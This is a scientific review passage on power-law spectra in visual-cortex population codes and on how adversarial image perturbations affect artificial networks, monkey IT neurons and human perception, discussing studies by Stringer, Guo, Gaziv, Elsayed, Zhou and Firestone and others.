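A code is smooth, or differentiable, if very small changes in the stimulus produce proportionally small changes in the response. Stringer and colleagues proved that if a code is smooth, its variances must fall faster than 1/n^(1 + 2/d), where d is the number of independent ways in which the stimuli vary. The proof applies in the limit of infinitely many neurons and stimuli.

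A model in Tatsukawa and Teramae (2025), *The cortical critical power law balances energy and information*, shows where the bound comes from. The stimulus is a single angle θ, so d is 1. Each frequency n contributes two components to the population's response:

n^(−α/2) · cos nθ and n^(−α/2) · sin nθ.

The variance of each component is proportional to n^(−α). A wave with n cycles is n times as steep as a wave of the same height with one cycle, so the two components together add n² · n^(−α), or n^(2−α), to the squared slope of the response. The total squared slope is

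S = Σ n^(2−α).

As the number of frequencies grows, this sum stays finite only if α is greater than 3, which is 1 + 2/d for d = 1. If α is 3.5, for example, the sum levels off at about 2.6. If α is 2, every term equals 1, so the sum grows without limit. With 10,000 frequencies, the squared slope is 10,000, and the response changes 100 times as fast as it would with the lowest frequency alone.

For stimuli with d dimensions, the number of wave patterns with a frequency up to k grows as k^d, so the nth component has a frequency of roughly n^(1/d). It adds about n^(2/d − α) to the squared slope, so the sum stays finite only if α is greater than 1 + 2/d. If the spectrum falls more slowly than this, the code is fractal, meaning the response is jagged at every scale and even extremely similar stimuli can evoke clearly different activity.

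Stringer and colleagues tested the theorem with simpler sets of stimuli, including photographs reduced to a few dimensions and gratings that differed only in direction.

| Stimuli | d | Lower bound for a smooth code | Measured exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gratings | 1 | 3 | 3.51 |
| Reduced photographs | 4 | 1.5 | 1.65 |
| Reduced photographs | 8 | 1.25 | 1.49 |
| Full photographs | very large | just above 1 | 1.04 |

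The exponent changed with the stimuli but stayed above the bound each time. Stringer and colleagues concluded that mouse V1 uses nearly as many dimensions as a smooth code allows. Even the steep spectrum for gratings contains more fine detail than textbook models predict. According to *AI-discovered tuning equations explain high-dimensional population codes*, a 2026 conference abstract, the usual smooth tuning curves would make the spectrum decay exponentially instead of as a power law.

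### Can a smooth code still be fooled?

If V1's code were fractal, a change in the image too small to see could greatly alter V1's activity, and later areas would have to handle the difference. A smooth code avoids this, but it may still be easy to attack for several reasons.

A smooth response can still be very steep. The linear readout of pixels in the earlier example is smooth but highly sensitive to aligned changes. The theorem requires the slope to be finite but doesn't limit how large it can be. The sum S also describes the slope averaged over stimuli, whereas an attacker searches for the worst image and direction.

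The theorem shows that a smooth code must have a steep enough spectrum, but a code with a steep spectrum need not be smooth. For example, if every neuron switches from silent to active when an angle passes 90 degrees, all the variance lies along one component. The spectrum is then as steep as possible, but the response jumps at 90 degrees.

Roughness at small scales would be hard to detect in recordings. The 2,800 photographs differed from one another far more than an image differs from its adversarial version. In *Discrete signaling mediates chaotic regularization in recurrent neural networks*, Bauer, Keup and colleagues (2026) modelled a network in which tiny differences between inputs grow chaotically. Its code was rough at small scales but varied smoothly over larger differences. Its exponent was about 0.97, which is below the bound, as expected for a rough code, but experiments can hardly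 distinguish that from 1.

Vulnerability to small changes in activity also depends on the readout. If α is 1, ordinary images move the 1,000th component only about 1/32 as far as they move the first. A correspondingly small change in activity can therefore reverse a readout that relies on that component, even if the code is smooth, while a readout that relies on the first few components might tolerate a rough code.

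Tatsukawa and Teramae examined the second possibility with Fisher information, a measure of how precisely a stimulus can be estimated from noisy responses. For small noise of strength σ₁ in the stimulus and σ₀ in each neuron, the information is

I = S / (σ₀² + σ₁²S).

As a code becomes rougher, S grows without limit, but I approaches a maximum of 1/σ₁². With both noise strengths at 0.01, a smooth code with an exponent of 3.5 provides about 72% of that maximum. A fractal code provides all of it, because the best decoder can rely on the low frequencies. Tatsukawa and Teramae therefore reject the assumption that a fractal code must be poor. However, their result concerns random noise and the best possible decoder, and a brain may not have that decoder.

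### Tests in artificial networks

Nassar and colleagues tested whether a 1/n spectrum makes a network harder to attack. They trained networks on handwritten digits with a penalty that pushed the variances in a hidden layer towards 1/n from the tenth component onwards. In a network with one hidden layer of 2,000 units, the penalty clearly improved accuracy under two attacks, the fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent, although training included no attacked images. The network was still far less robust than networks with the best defences.

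The penalty also spread the activity over many more dimensions than in the ordinary network. The improvement therefore did not come from a steeper spectrum, as we would expect it to if smoothness were the whole explanation. Nassar and colleagues did not report transfer attacks, which could have helped rule out gradient masking.

Deeper networks gave mixed results. In a fully connected network with three hidden layers, a 1/n spectrum in the last layer alone made no difference, but imposing the penalty on all three layers helped. Forcing the middle layer to have a flat spectrum made the network more fragile, and a 1/n spectrum in the last layer did not fix this. In a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image, the penalty on the last layer was enough. Measuring a favourable spectrum at one stage of a brain's visual system would likewise reveal little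 about the stages before and after it.

A different penalty, which directly reduced the gradient of the network's error with respect to the image, made networks more robust to attack than any of these did. Those networks didn't have 1/n spectra, so a 1/n spectrum isn't necessary for robustness. The result for the last layer of the fully connected network shows that it isn't always sufficient either.

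*Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* (Kong, Margalit and colleagues, 2022) compared existing image classifiers with recordings from 166 neurons in macaque V1. The neurons' spectrum had an exponent close to 1, as in mice, though the sample was small. Two adversarially trained classifiers had higher exponents than ordinary versions of the same networks, but still well below 1. This fits the theorem, since attacks can still fool adversarially trained networks.

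The pattern was much weaker across 40 classifiers. The correlation between accuracy under attack and the exponent was 0.36, so the exponent accounted for about 13% of the variation in accuracy. This correlation also depended on how the researchers chose the layer to compare with V1. Accuracy under attack correlated more strongly, at 0.77, with how well a network predicted the responses of the macaque neurons.

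Kong and colleagues suggest that fine detail may explain part of the difference. Ordinary classifiers had many units that responded most strongly to very fine patterns, robust ones had fewer, and macaque V1 has relatively few such neurons. Ignoring fine patterns would steepen the spectrum and remove one route for attacks, so the exponent could be a side effect of robustness instead of its cause. That would also explain why robustness came with more dimensions in Nassar and colleagues' experiment but fewer in the classifiers of Kong and colleagues.

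### Scale-free codes in people

Researchers call a code scale-free when its variance follows a power law, because the variance then falls by the same factor from the 10th component to the 100th as from the 100th to the 1,000th. Gauthaman, Ménard and Bonner (2025), in *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex*, looked for such codes in brain scans of people who had each viewed about 10,000 photographs. They found the components in one part of the data and measured the variance on held-out images. The spectrum was consistent with a power law from the first component to nearly the 10,000th, and results were similar across areas V1 to V4.

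After rotating one person's activity space to match another's, Gauthaman and colleagues also found shared responses over more than 100 components. They found only about ten when they matched the brains by anatomy alone. This similarity might help a perturbation transfer from one brain to another, but brains that share components may not have the same steep directions.

The human exponent was about 1.6, but it cannot be compared directly with the value of 1 in mice because the two studies used different estimators. Each point in the scans also combines the activity of roughly 100,000 neurons. *Spatial-scale invariant properties of visual cortex in mammals*, a conference abstract, reports that applying the same estimator to recordings of single mouse neurons and to human scans gives power laws over more than 1,000 dimensions in both. Gauthaman and colleagues caution that other slowly falling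 curves might fit their data as well. They also found a similar slope in a frontal region outside the visual system, though the signal there was far weaker, so the pattern may not be specific to vision.

The power law may not be universal across visual areas. Ghosh, Chorghay and colleagues (2025), in *Why all roads don't lead to Rome*, applied the method of Stringer and colleagues to the same collection of scans. In most areas the spectrum followed a power law with an exponent near 1, but in several higher areas, including parts of the temporal lobe, a power law fitted poorly. An artificial network that learned general features from unlabelled photographs also had a power-law spectrum, but lost it when the researchers trained it further to name objects. Ghosh and colleagues propose that areas lose the pattern as they specialise. They did not test whether losing the power law also made the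 network easier to fool with adversarial attacks.

### Does the power law hold up?

The conclusion that V1's code is only just smooth depends on an exponent very close to 1, so small measurement errors matter. *Bayesian interpolation for power laws in neural data analysis* (Davidovich and Roudi, 2022) reanalysed the mouse data with different assumptions about noise and different ranges of components. For photographs, the exponents of individual recordings fell on both sides of the bound, and the uncertainty was too large to establish whether the code was smooth. For simpler stimuli, the exponents were well above the bound under all the assumptions tested.

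Pospisil and Pillow raised the more basic objection that noise can tilt the components away from the directions in which image-related activity varies most, so the cross-validated method measures variance along the wrong directions. In simulations based on the original seven recordings, the method underestimated the exponent. They instead made unbiased estimates of the averages of the variances, their squares and their higher powers, then found the spectrum that best matched them.

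The result was a broken power law, with an exponent of about 0.5 over the first ten components and about 1.2 after that. The first ten hold about 30% of the variance, as they would under an exact 1/n law, but variance declines faster than 1/n across the remaining components. On average, 357 components account for 75% of the variance, compared with 902 under the 1/n law. The journal version, *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in the visual cortex* (2025), reaches the same overall conclusion.

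This correction makes a smooth code more plausible, because the theorem concerns the later components and 1.2 is comfortably above 1. But it also undermines the claim that V1's code is at the limit of smoothness, which was the best evidence that evolution or learning has pushed the code as far as the theorem allows.

Other estimates depend even more on the method. *Quasi-universal scaling in mouse-brain neuronal activity stems from edge-of-instability critical dynamics* (2021) reports exponents below 1 throughout the mouse brain, but the experiment did not allow cross-validation, so the spectra include activity unrelated to the stimuli. In *Structure is in the zoom*, Amin (2026) studied a different exponent, the rate at which the participation ratio grows as more data are added. In a single recording of 11,311 neurons, this exponent was 0.25 when Amin added random stimuli, 0.30 when adding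 grating directions in order and 0.35 when adding neighbouring neurons. This is a reason not to treat any such exponent as a property of the brain alone, although it does not refute the 1/n law.

### Using capacity or resisting noise

Suppose each of 100 neurons carries a signal and an equal amount of independent noise. If every neuron represents a different feature, the population represents 100 features, each with a signal no larger than its noise. If all the neurons represent the same feature, averaging their responses reduces the noise tenfold, but the population represents only that feature. The flatter the spectrum, the more features the population can represent, but the less reliably it represents each one.

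Mouse V1 does both to some extent. Pospisil and Pillow found that the first ten components had on average 7.7 times the signal-to-noise ratio of a typical neuron, while hundreds of later components carried finer detail. Stringer and colleagues explained this balance as the flattest spectrum that keeps the code smooth. In Tatsukawa and Teramae's alternative model, exponents below the bound add no information but require more neural activity, so even a small penalty on energy use makes the bound the best choice. A tail exponent of 1.2 weakens both explanations, since both predict a value close to 1.

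The spectrum's shape could also come from noise rather than a need for smoothness. Pospisil and Pillow cite earlier work by Joseph Atick and Norman Redlich showing that the most efficient linear code has a flat spectrum when the input is clean and a steep one when it is noisy. The broken power law might simply reflect how much noise reaches V1.

Whatever the explanation, redundancy protects mainly against noise that arises separately in each neuron. An altered image reaches all 100 neurons through the same eye, and if they represent the same feature, it shifts their responses in the same direction. Averaging reduces the separate noise but not this shared shift, so a code can become much more consistent across repeated showings of an image without becoming any more robust to altered images.

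## Can small image changes steer neurons in the monkey's visual cortex?

The spectrum of a population code describes its average sensitivity over many images, but an attacker needs only one change that works. To search for such changes in monkeys, experimenters use guide models fitted to the animal's own neurons. A perturbation might change a single neuron's response, shift a population's response in a chosen direction, or change what the animal judges the picture to show. Each effect must be shown separately, because a neuron can change its firing rate without affecting any decision.

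### Recording, fitting and testing

Surgeons implant arrays of fine electrodes in V4 or IT. An electrode usually picks up spikes from several neighbouring neurons, so researchers speak of recording sites. The monkey keeps its eyes on a dot while photographs appear for about a tenth of a second each. Overnight, the researchers build the guide model by taking a network already trained on photographs, choosing one of its inner layers, and fitting weights that predict each site's firing rate from that layer's activity. They can then compute the gradient of the predicted firing rate with respect to the pixels, and use projected gradient descent to find an image change that should raise or lower the rate.

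The next day, the monkey sees the original and altered images in random order. The researchers can use the new responses to improve the guide model and repeat the cycle, which is why they call the method closed-loop.

Pouya Bashivan, Kohitij Kar and James DiCarlo used this approach in V4 in 2019, with a guide model based on AlexNet, an early image classifier. According to Yuan and colleagues, some of the synthetic images activated chosen neurons more strongly than hundreds of naturalistic pictures did. Others strongly activated one neuron without activating the other neurons being recorded. The experiment showed that researchers can use a model to find the images a neuron responds to strongly. But because it put no effective limit on how much an image could change, it did not show that the neuron is sensitive to small changes in an ordinary photograph.

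### How far can a faint change move one site?

Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, set strict limits on the change. If r(x) is a site's response to image x, its sensitivity at that image is

s(x, ε) = max |r(x) − r(x + δ)|, over all changes δ with an L2 size below ε.

They averaged this over many images and divided it by σ, the standard deviation of the site's responses to different unaltered photographs. Dividing by σ puts neurons' responses, which are measured in spikes per second, on the same scale as those of units in an artificial network.

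The budgets ranged from 1 to 10. Turning a single pixel from black to white has an L2 size of √3, or about 1.73, which exceeds the smallest budget. Spread evenly over a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a change of size 1 alters each value by about two-thirds of the smallest step in an 8-bit file. Guo and colleagues also showed people pairs of images for 100 milliseconds each and asked whether the two were identical. With perturbations of size 1, people were right 51% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were right 97.4% of the time when the two images were different photographs.

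The guide model was an adversarially trained ResNet-50 (L2 budget of 2) with a linear mapping to 21 sites in IT. The mapping was random at first. Over six days, the researchers retrained the whole model after each session on the responses to both clean and altered images, and used new photographs the next day. The effect of a perturbation of size 1 grew 2.7-fold between the second day and the sixth. Random noise and blending towards a photograph of another class had much less effect than these perturbations.

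The researchers then measured artificial networks in the same way, using the layer just before the class scores. In a standard ResNet-50, perturbations moved the units by more than 10σ on average. The IT sites were roughly ten times less sensitive, which fits the common belief that primate vision is more robust. But the units of two models adversarially trained with an L2 budget of 3 were slightly less sensitive than the IT sites.

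Small perturbations could also override a site's apparent preference for certain objects. The researchers found which of 1,000 categories each site responded to most and least (one site, for example, responded weakly to dogs), then perturbed images from the least preferred category. On average, a perturbation of size 4.0 was enough for these images to drive a site as strongly as its preferred category did. At size 10, the perturbed images evoked an average of 310 spikes per second across 17 sites, compared with 216 for the preferred categories. The perturbed images usually did not look like the preferred category.

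All the recorded sites were sensitive in this way. The researchers tested three sites more closely with 100 photographs and found effective perturbations near most of the photographs.

### Why the measured sensitivity is a lower bound

Sensitivity depends on the most effective perturbation within the budget, so any observed effect is only a lower bound. The effect grew over six days, which shows that the early guide models missed more effective changes. For the artificial networks, Guo and colleagues had the true gradients and kept the best of 100 attacks from random starting points. The comparison therefore favours the neurons, and a better search in IT could only make them look more sensitive.

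Noise could also have made the effect look larger than it was. Suppose a perturbation has no effect, but noise makes the measured difference +2 spikes half the time and −2 the other half. The average absolute difference would be 2. To avoid this, the researchers counted a difference as positive if it went in the direction the model had predicted and as negative otherwise. Pure noise then averages to zero, and wrong predictions lower the estimate.

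The evidence that single IT sites are sensitive to faint image changes is strong, although it comes from only 21 sites. The comparison with robust models is narrower than the paper's title suggests. Those models were trained against L2 changes, the same kind used in the test, so they might not match IT for other kinds of change. Guo and colleagues also compared only individual units, and did not compare how often the network and the animal recognise an altered object.

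They were puzzled that perception seems so stable when its components are so sensitive. They suggest that primate recognition may not actually be robust, or that some unknown mechanism corrects errors across the population or in a later area. A simpler possibility is that a perturbation aimed at one site may barely affect a linear readout, even if nothing corrects the error. Suppose a decision depends on a weighted sum of activity at 100 sites, each with a weight of 0.1. Raising activity at one site by 5 units raises the sum by only 0.5, while raising it at every site by 0.5 units raises the sum by 5, although both changes in activity have the same L2 size. To change the decision substantially, an attacker would have to move the population in the direction that the readout uses.

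### Moving a population in a chosen direction

Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, tried to shift the activity of a group of IT sites in a direction chosen beforehand without changing it in other directions. They split each change in activity into an intended part, along the chosen direction, and a side effect at right angles to it. They divided the length of the side effect by √(n − 1), where n is the number of sites, to get a typical value per unwanted direction. For example, if the goal is to raise the response of only the first of three sites and the responses change by (3, 0.5, −0.5), the intended part is 3 and the side effect has a length of about 0.71, or 0.5 per unwanted direction.

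The researchers rescaled the responses so that one standard unit is the standard deviation of a site's responses to natural images. Four units cover roughly the whole range of those responses. The rescaling also removed correlations between sites.

They ran six two-day experiments in three monkeys, usually with about ten sites. On the first day they recorded responses to more than 10,000 photographs. They then fitted a robust ResNet-50 of the kind Guo and colleagues had used, and computed perturbations for photographs not used in the fitting. On the second day they typically showed each clean or altered image 40 times.

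In one experiment with seven sites, the goal was to raise activity at one site without changing it at the other six. The table shows the results for three target sites over 50 photographs.

| Target site | Responses to clean images (spikes per second) | Average response to altered images | Average rise (standard units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54–294 | 514 | 5.4 |
| 2 | 78–223 | 252 | 3.8 |
| 3 | 27–164 | 152 | 3.5 |

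The first two sites fired faster on average than they had for any of the clean images, while the third stayed just below its natural maximum. The other sites in the group usually changed little.

Four more experiments used directions that combined several sites. The average shift along the chosen direction was 2.7 units, about two and a half times the side effect per unwanted direction. The side effects differed from image to image, so averaging over images partly cancelled them and raised the ratio to almost five. Later brain areas might achieve the same cancellation if they combine activity over a second or two.

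The control is less precise than these ratios may suggest. With ten sites, there are nine directions at right angles to the target. A side effect of about 1.07 units in each gives a total of √9 × 1.07, or about 3.2 units, slightly more than the intended shift of 2.7 units. The population still moved further in the chosen direction than in a typical other one. In three of the four experiments, the researchers also mostly chose directions that the guide model predicted would be easy, so 2.7 units may overstate what is possible in a random direction. The model ranked the directions by difficulty fairly well, but it generally predicted larger shifts than the neurons showed.

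Gaziv and colleagues also used the model to look for a single perturbation that would work when added to any image. With this constraint, the predicted shift fell to about zero. They did not test this in monkeys. If the prediction is right, steering a population during natural viewing would require a new perturbation each time the eyes move.

The researchers approximated natural viewing by cutting eight patches from each of 12 smartphone photographs and showing them in sequence for about 180 milliseconds each. Perturbing each patch separately produced an average shift of 2.9 units, compared with 3.2 in the usual laboratory procedure. However, they had prepared all the perturbations in advance, which they could not do for a freely moving animal.

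The results show control over small groups of recorded neurons, but IT contains about 10 million neurons, and the effects of the perturbations on the unrecorded ones are unknown. The images are also weaker evidence of adversarial sensitivity than those of Guo and colleagues, because the objective penalised side effects but not the size of the image change. Gaziv and colleagues describe the changes as nearly imperceptible, but this was a judgement by eye.

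### Why good predictions do not guarantee control

Researchers usually judge a model of the visual cortex by how well it predicts neurons' responses to new photographs. Many networks predict these responses about equally well, but they differ greatly in how well researchers can use them to steer neurons.

*Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences* (Prince, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared a standard ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one. The researchers recorded from face-selective parts of IT in two monkeys and fitted both models to the responses to 800 photographs. The two models predicted responses to other photographs about equally well. For each of the five most reliable sites, the researchers then used each model to turn each of ten photographs into a series of 11 images that should raise the site's activity from low to high in even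 steps.

In the first monkey, the average correlation between the intended and measured responses was 0.855 for the robust model and 0.470 for the standard one. In the second monkey, the correlations were 0.711 and 0.308. The robust model tended to change the contours of faces, whereas the standard model changed textures such as hair and fur. Prince and colleagues also made images for which one model predicted a strong response and the other a weak one. Only the robust model's predictions correlated positively with the neurons' responses.

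The advantage does not seem specific to one architecture or brain area. Wang (2025) describes a larger experiment in the conference abstract *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium*. The experiment used five monkeys, recordings from V3, V4 and the front of IT, and guide models based on ten networks. Most of the networks had similar predictive accuracy, but adversarially trained versions of ResNet and a vision transformer steered neurons in the intended way most consistently.

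Wang, Prince and colleagues (2026) offer a mathematical explanation in *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control*. A fitted model predicts a response as w · x, where x lists the image's features and w their weights. To raise the response, an experimenter changes the image so that its features move along w. Natural images vary greatly in some features but very little in others, especially those that describe fine detail. A model can therefore give a fine-detail feature a badly wrong weight without making noticeable errors on natural images.

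Suppose a neuron responds only to a coarse feature, which has a standard deviation of 1 across photographs, and not to a fine feature, which has a standard deviation of 0.01. If a model of the neuron gives these features weights of (1, 3) instead of the correct (1, 0), its predictions still have a correlation above 0.999 with the neuron's responses. If an experimenter then changes the features by a total L2 size of 1 along the fitted weights, the change is (0.32, 0.95), mostly in the fine feature. The model predicts a rise of 3.2, but the neuron's response rises by only 0.32. With the correct weights, a change of the same size would have raised it by 1.

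The same model would correctly predict the effect of changing only the coarse feature. This explains why, in Wang and colleagues' wider comparison of models, some that could not drive neurons themselves could still predict which images from other models would work. Models that failed at control also tended to produce fine, high-frequency patterns, as the theory predicts. Adversarial training makes a network less responsive to many of these patterns, so a mapping fitted to such a network has fewer useless directions to draw on. This plausibly explains why robust models do better, though the linear theory is a simplification because a network's sensitive directions change from image to image.

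Similar differences appear in models of the human brain. McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025), in *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes*, fitted 14 existing networks and several robust versions of ResNet-50 to brain scans from four people, modelling three regions that respond most to faces, bodies and places. Perturbations with an L2 budget of 5 greatly changed the standard models' predictions, while shuffled versions had little effect. But a perturbation computed on one standard model barely affected another, even when the two predicted the brain scans about equally well. The models' most sensitive directions were almost at right angles to one another.

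If standard models disagree about which small changes matter, most of them must be wrong about the brain. Perturbations from robust models transferred better, especially when McNeal and Ratan Murty allowed changes large enough to have a set effect on the model that produced them. These larger changes made sense to a viewer; for the face region, for example, they made part of an image look more or less like a face. But the robust models shared an architecture and differed only in the strength of their adversarial training, which makes the transfer between them less impressive. The study was also entirely computational, so the altered images were not tested on people in a scanner.

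McNeal and Ratan Murty treat high sensitivity to imperceptible changes as a sign that a model differs from the brain. The results of Guo and colleagues complicate this argument, because real IT sites also respond to changes that people can hardly detect. A good model of those sites should therefore be sensitive to the same changes as the neurons. Each point in a brain scan averages over very many neurons, so its response may well be more stable, but researchers need to measure whether it is.

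A model that predicts brain data more accurately can be a worse guide for designing perturbations. According to the conference abstract *Small-scale adversarial perturbations expose key differences between ANN-based vision encoding models*, adversarial training made models of the brain more stable but less accurate on brain data. Connecting each point in the brain to only a few of the network's features made the models more stable without this loss. When Guo and colleagues chose their guide model, they compared several layers and strengths of adversarial training, and could tell the candidates apart most clearly by testing whether their perturbations changed the responses of IT neurons.

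### From neurons to judgements

Yuan and colleagues came closest to connecting changes in neurons with changes in judgement. They altered human faces to look like monkey faces, monkey faces to look like human ones, and noise patterns to look like human faces. The changes had a mean squared error of 200 to 800 on the 0–255 scale. They tried several methods, from simply blending an image with the closest picture of the target category to using a guide model fitted to 22 face-selective neurons in one monkey. With the guide model, they chose perturbations to make the predicted activity match the monkey's average response to the target category.

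The researchers recorded from face-selective neurons in two monkeys and trained classifiers to tell human from monkey faces using the neurons' activity. The classifiers were about 98% accurate on unaltered faces. With the largest changes, they labelled 21% of altered human faces as monkeys for the most effective method and 19% for the guide model. But the rate was still 16% when the researchers added the most effective method's changes upside down as a control, so this is weak evidence of a targeted effect on the neurons. The results for monkey faces were impossible to interpret because blurring and other general damage also made the classifiers label these faces as human. The clearest neural result was for noise patterns. The classifiers labelled up to 91% of them as faces when the researchers blended them with a face, compared with at most 16% after general damage.

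The same images also changed people's answers. Participants saw each picture for at least a second, whereas earlier experiments had shown images only very briefly. At the largest change, they called 64% of human faces monkeys when the perturbation came from the guide model, compared with at most 14% for the control images. The guide model had this effect even though it was fitted to only a few neurons in a single monkey. In the other two directions, simple blending worked best.

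Images that shifted the monkeys' neurons further towards the target category tended to fool more people. The correlation was modest for single images, but about as high as it could be given the differences between individuals. This suggests that the monkeys' neurons and people's judgements depend on similar features. It does not show that the changes in these neurons caused people's judgements to change, because the neurons were in monkeys.

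Yuan and colleagues estimated that changing images by a mean squared error of 750 would make people label half of the human faces as monkeys. An error of 2.1 was enough for a group of 14 artificial networks. The difference is 357-fold in mean squared error but only about 19-fold in L2 size. The true difference may be smaller, since attackers can optimise images for networks far more easily than for people. Image changes computed on the networks had almost no effect on monkey neurons and were generally ineffective on people.

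The table puts these changes on a common scale, with the grey images of Yuan and colleagues treated as having three identical colour channels.

| Effect of the change | L2 size, 224 × 224 colour image | Mean squared error, 0–255 scale |
|---|---|---|
| People cannot reliably detect it in a brief showing (Guo and colleagues) | 1 | 0.4 |
| Networks classify half of human faces as monkeys (Yuan and colleagues) | 2.2 | 2.1 |
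| An IT site responds to its least preferred category as strongly as to its favourite (Guo and colleagues) | 4.0 | 7 |
| The same sites respond well beyond that level (Guo and colleagues) | 10 | 43 |
| People call half of human faces monkeys (Yuan and colleagues) | 42 | 750 |

Changing a judgement therefore required an image change about four times as large as the one needed to push a single site's response above its level for its preferred category. Part of this gap may arise because a decision depends on more than one site. Part of it probably arises because Yuan and colleagues used a standard network as their guide model, and such networks later proved poor at steering neurons. In 2023 Gaziv, Michael Lee and DiCarlo used robust guide models to change what people reported seeing, but they did not record neurons.

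In the experiments by Guo, Yuan, Gaziv and their colleagues, the monkeys only had to keep their eyes on the screen, so their judgements were not tested. A monkey may still see an ordinary dog when a faint change to the picture makes an IT site respond more strongly than it does to the category that normally drives it most.

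## Can small image changes alter what people see?

People can report what they see in a picture, which recordings from a monkey's cortex do not show. Since 2018, researchers have used artificial networks to compute image perturbations, then asked people to label the altered images, compare them, or guess how a machine had labelled them. In some experiments the perturbations shifted people's choices by two percentage points, while in others people stopped naming the original object about nine times out of ten. Most of the difference comes from the task, the size of the perturbation and the network used to compute it.

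### A pull on hurried choices

Elsayed and colleagues computed their perturbations on ten image classifiers together, because a perturbation that fools many networks is more likely to fool another system. They added a layer to the front of each classifier to blur the image more with distance from the centre, as the eye does. This kept the perturbations from relying on detail that viewers could not see. No pixel value could change by more than 32 on a scale of 0 to 255.

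The 38 participants saw each picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by ten high-contrast random patterns that cut short further processing. They then pressed one of two buttons to classify the picture as a cat or dog, a spider or snake, or broccoli or cabbage, depending on the session. People make mistakes at such short exposures even on unaltered images, so a small loss of accuracy is measurable. The brain also has little time to send signals back from later visual areas to earlier ones, a kind of processing these classifiers lack.

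To control for loss of image quality, the researchers also tested each perturbation upside down. The flipped pattern has the same size in both norms and a similar texture, but no longer lines up with the edges and surfaces it was computed for. On two networks held back for testing, the upright perturbations succeeded 57–89% of the time, while the flipped ones changed fewer than 1.5% of the answers.

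People also made more mistakes when the perturbation was the right way up than when it was flipped. This was true of 22 of 35 people who judged cats and dogs, 16 of 24 who judged spiders and snakes, and 23 of 32 who judged vegetables. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports an average increase in the error rate of 4 to 9 percentage points (95% confidence interval) for this experiment.

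When people have only two answers to choose from, an error does not show that they saw the category the attacker intended, so Elsayed and colleagues added a condition in which both answers were wrong. For example, they might perturb a picture of an aeroplane towards "dog", with a slightly higher perturbation limit of 40/255, and ask whether it showed a cat or a dog. Poor image quality alone would not favour either answer. People chose the targeted animal or vegetable significantly more than half the time in all three groups. This preference was significant among quick answers but not among the slowest ones.

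This condition is better evidence of a directed influence than the extra errors are. A perturbation that lines up with the picture may cause errors just by hiding an informative detail, such as the outline of an ear, that the flipped version leaves visible. When Veerabadran and colleagues gave 50 people unlimited time to tell cats from dogs, the error rate was 13.5% with the intended perturbations and 8.9% with the flipped ones. They accept that hidden detail may explain part of the original effect.

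With unlimited time, most people still named the original animal. Elsayed and colleagues suggested that signals travelling back and forth within the visual system might correct the error, or that people might remain vulnerable to perturbations that networks without such feedback cannot find. Their experiment could not distinguish between these explanations.

### Guessing a machine's label

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) asked whether people can work out why a network gave a strange answer. Many of their images were "fooling images", abstract patterns that a network confidently classifies as an object, rather than altered photographs. Others had visible patches of noise or unusual surface textures. They ran eight experiments with 1,800 people recruited online, usually telling participants that a machine had named the picture and asking them to guess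 the name.

People choosing between the network's label and a random one picked the network's label 74% of the time. When participants saw 48 labels at once, 88% of them agreed with the network more often than chance. That share was 90% when the researchers asked what the picture was without mentioning a machine. The researchers concluded that people and networks use some of the same image features.

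Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, objected that the last two figures are shares of participants rather than of answers. Someone guessing at random among 48 labels would match the network on one of 48 pictures on average, so a participant who matched it on two counted as agreeing with it, as did one who matched it on all 48. The original method also counted half of those who matched it exactly once, so a group of people guessing at random would have scored about 45%. The average participant agreed with the network on about 10% of the pictures, compared with 2% by chance, and none of the 335 participants agreed on even half.

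Dujmović and colleagues then ran five experiments of their own. In one, they changed only the alternative labels. For example, the network had called a glowing orange curve a volcano, and the researchers offered "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp" as alternatives because these could also fit the curve. People agreed with the network on 28.5% of the pictures when the alternatives were plausible, barely above the 25% expected by chance, and on 49.8% when the alternatives were random. Agreement also depended on which fooling images the researchers picked, even within the same categories. When the researchers generated their own patterns resembling television static, agreement was at chance.

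A blog post titled *An Adversarial (re)Analysis of Zhou/Firestone 2019* applied a stricter test to the original data, counting participants only if their agreement with the network exceeded chance by more than sampling error. The share who passed fell from 88% to 47% in the experiment with 48 labels, and from 81% to 8% in one with static-like images. The second drop exaggerates the problem because each person saw only eight of these images and had to match the network on at least half of them to pass, four times the chance rate. More seriously, participants in an experiment with altered handwritten digits tended to answer "8" whatever the network's label was.

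After these corrections, average agreement remains above chance, but it comes mainly from images that visibly share a colour, shape or texture with the network's category. Some, such as one labelled "chain-link fence", look like the object itself. Zhou and Firestone noted that an image can look like something without appearing to be that thing, as when a cloud resembles a dog. They also doubted that anyone could find the gibbon in the perturbed panda photograph. Their experiments show that some odd machine answers reflect features people can see, but provide little evidence about small changes to photographs.

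### Choosing between nearly identical pictures

Veerabadran and colleagues tested much smaller changes without any time pressure. They showed people two altered versions of the same photograph side by side and asked a question such as which one looked more like a cat. They changed each pixel by at most 2, 4, 8 or 16 levels on the 0–255 scale, using six networks together as the guide model. Close to 400 people took part in each of three main experiments. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for how far above 50% the rate of choosing the image favoured by the networks was.

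| First image | Second image | Excess over 50% | Possible flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat, perturbed to be more cat-like | Same cat, perturbed to be less cat-like | 3–5 points | The changes might only sharpen or blur the cat |
| Another object, perturbed towards "cat" | Same object, with the perturbation flipped left to right | 5–7 points | One image might look more distorted |
| Another object, perturbed towards "cat" | Same object, perturbed towards "truck" | 5–7 points | The question may seem meaningless |

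The third design is the most convincing because the researchers could show the same pair of images and change only the question. People tended to choose one image when asked which was more like a cat and the other when asked which was more like a truck. A general preference for the clearer or less distorted picture could not produce this reversal. In the second design, people saw the images with the intended perturbation as more distorted, but a further test indicated that this was not why they chose them.

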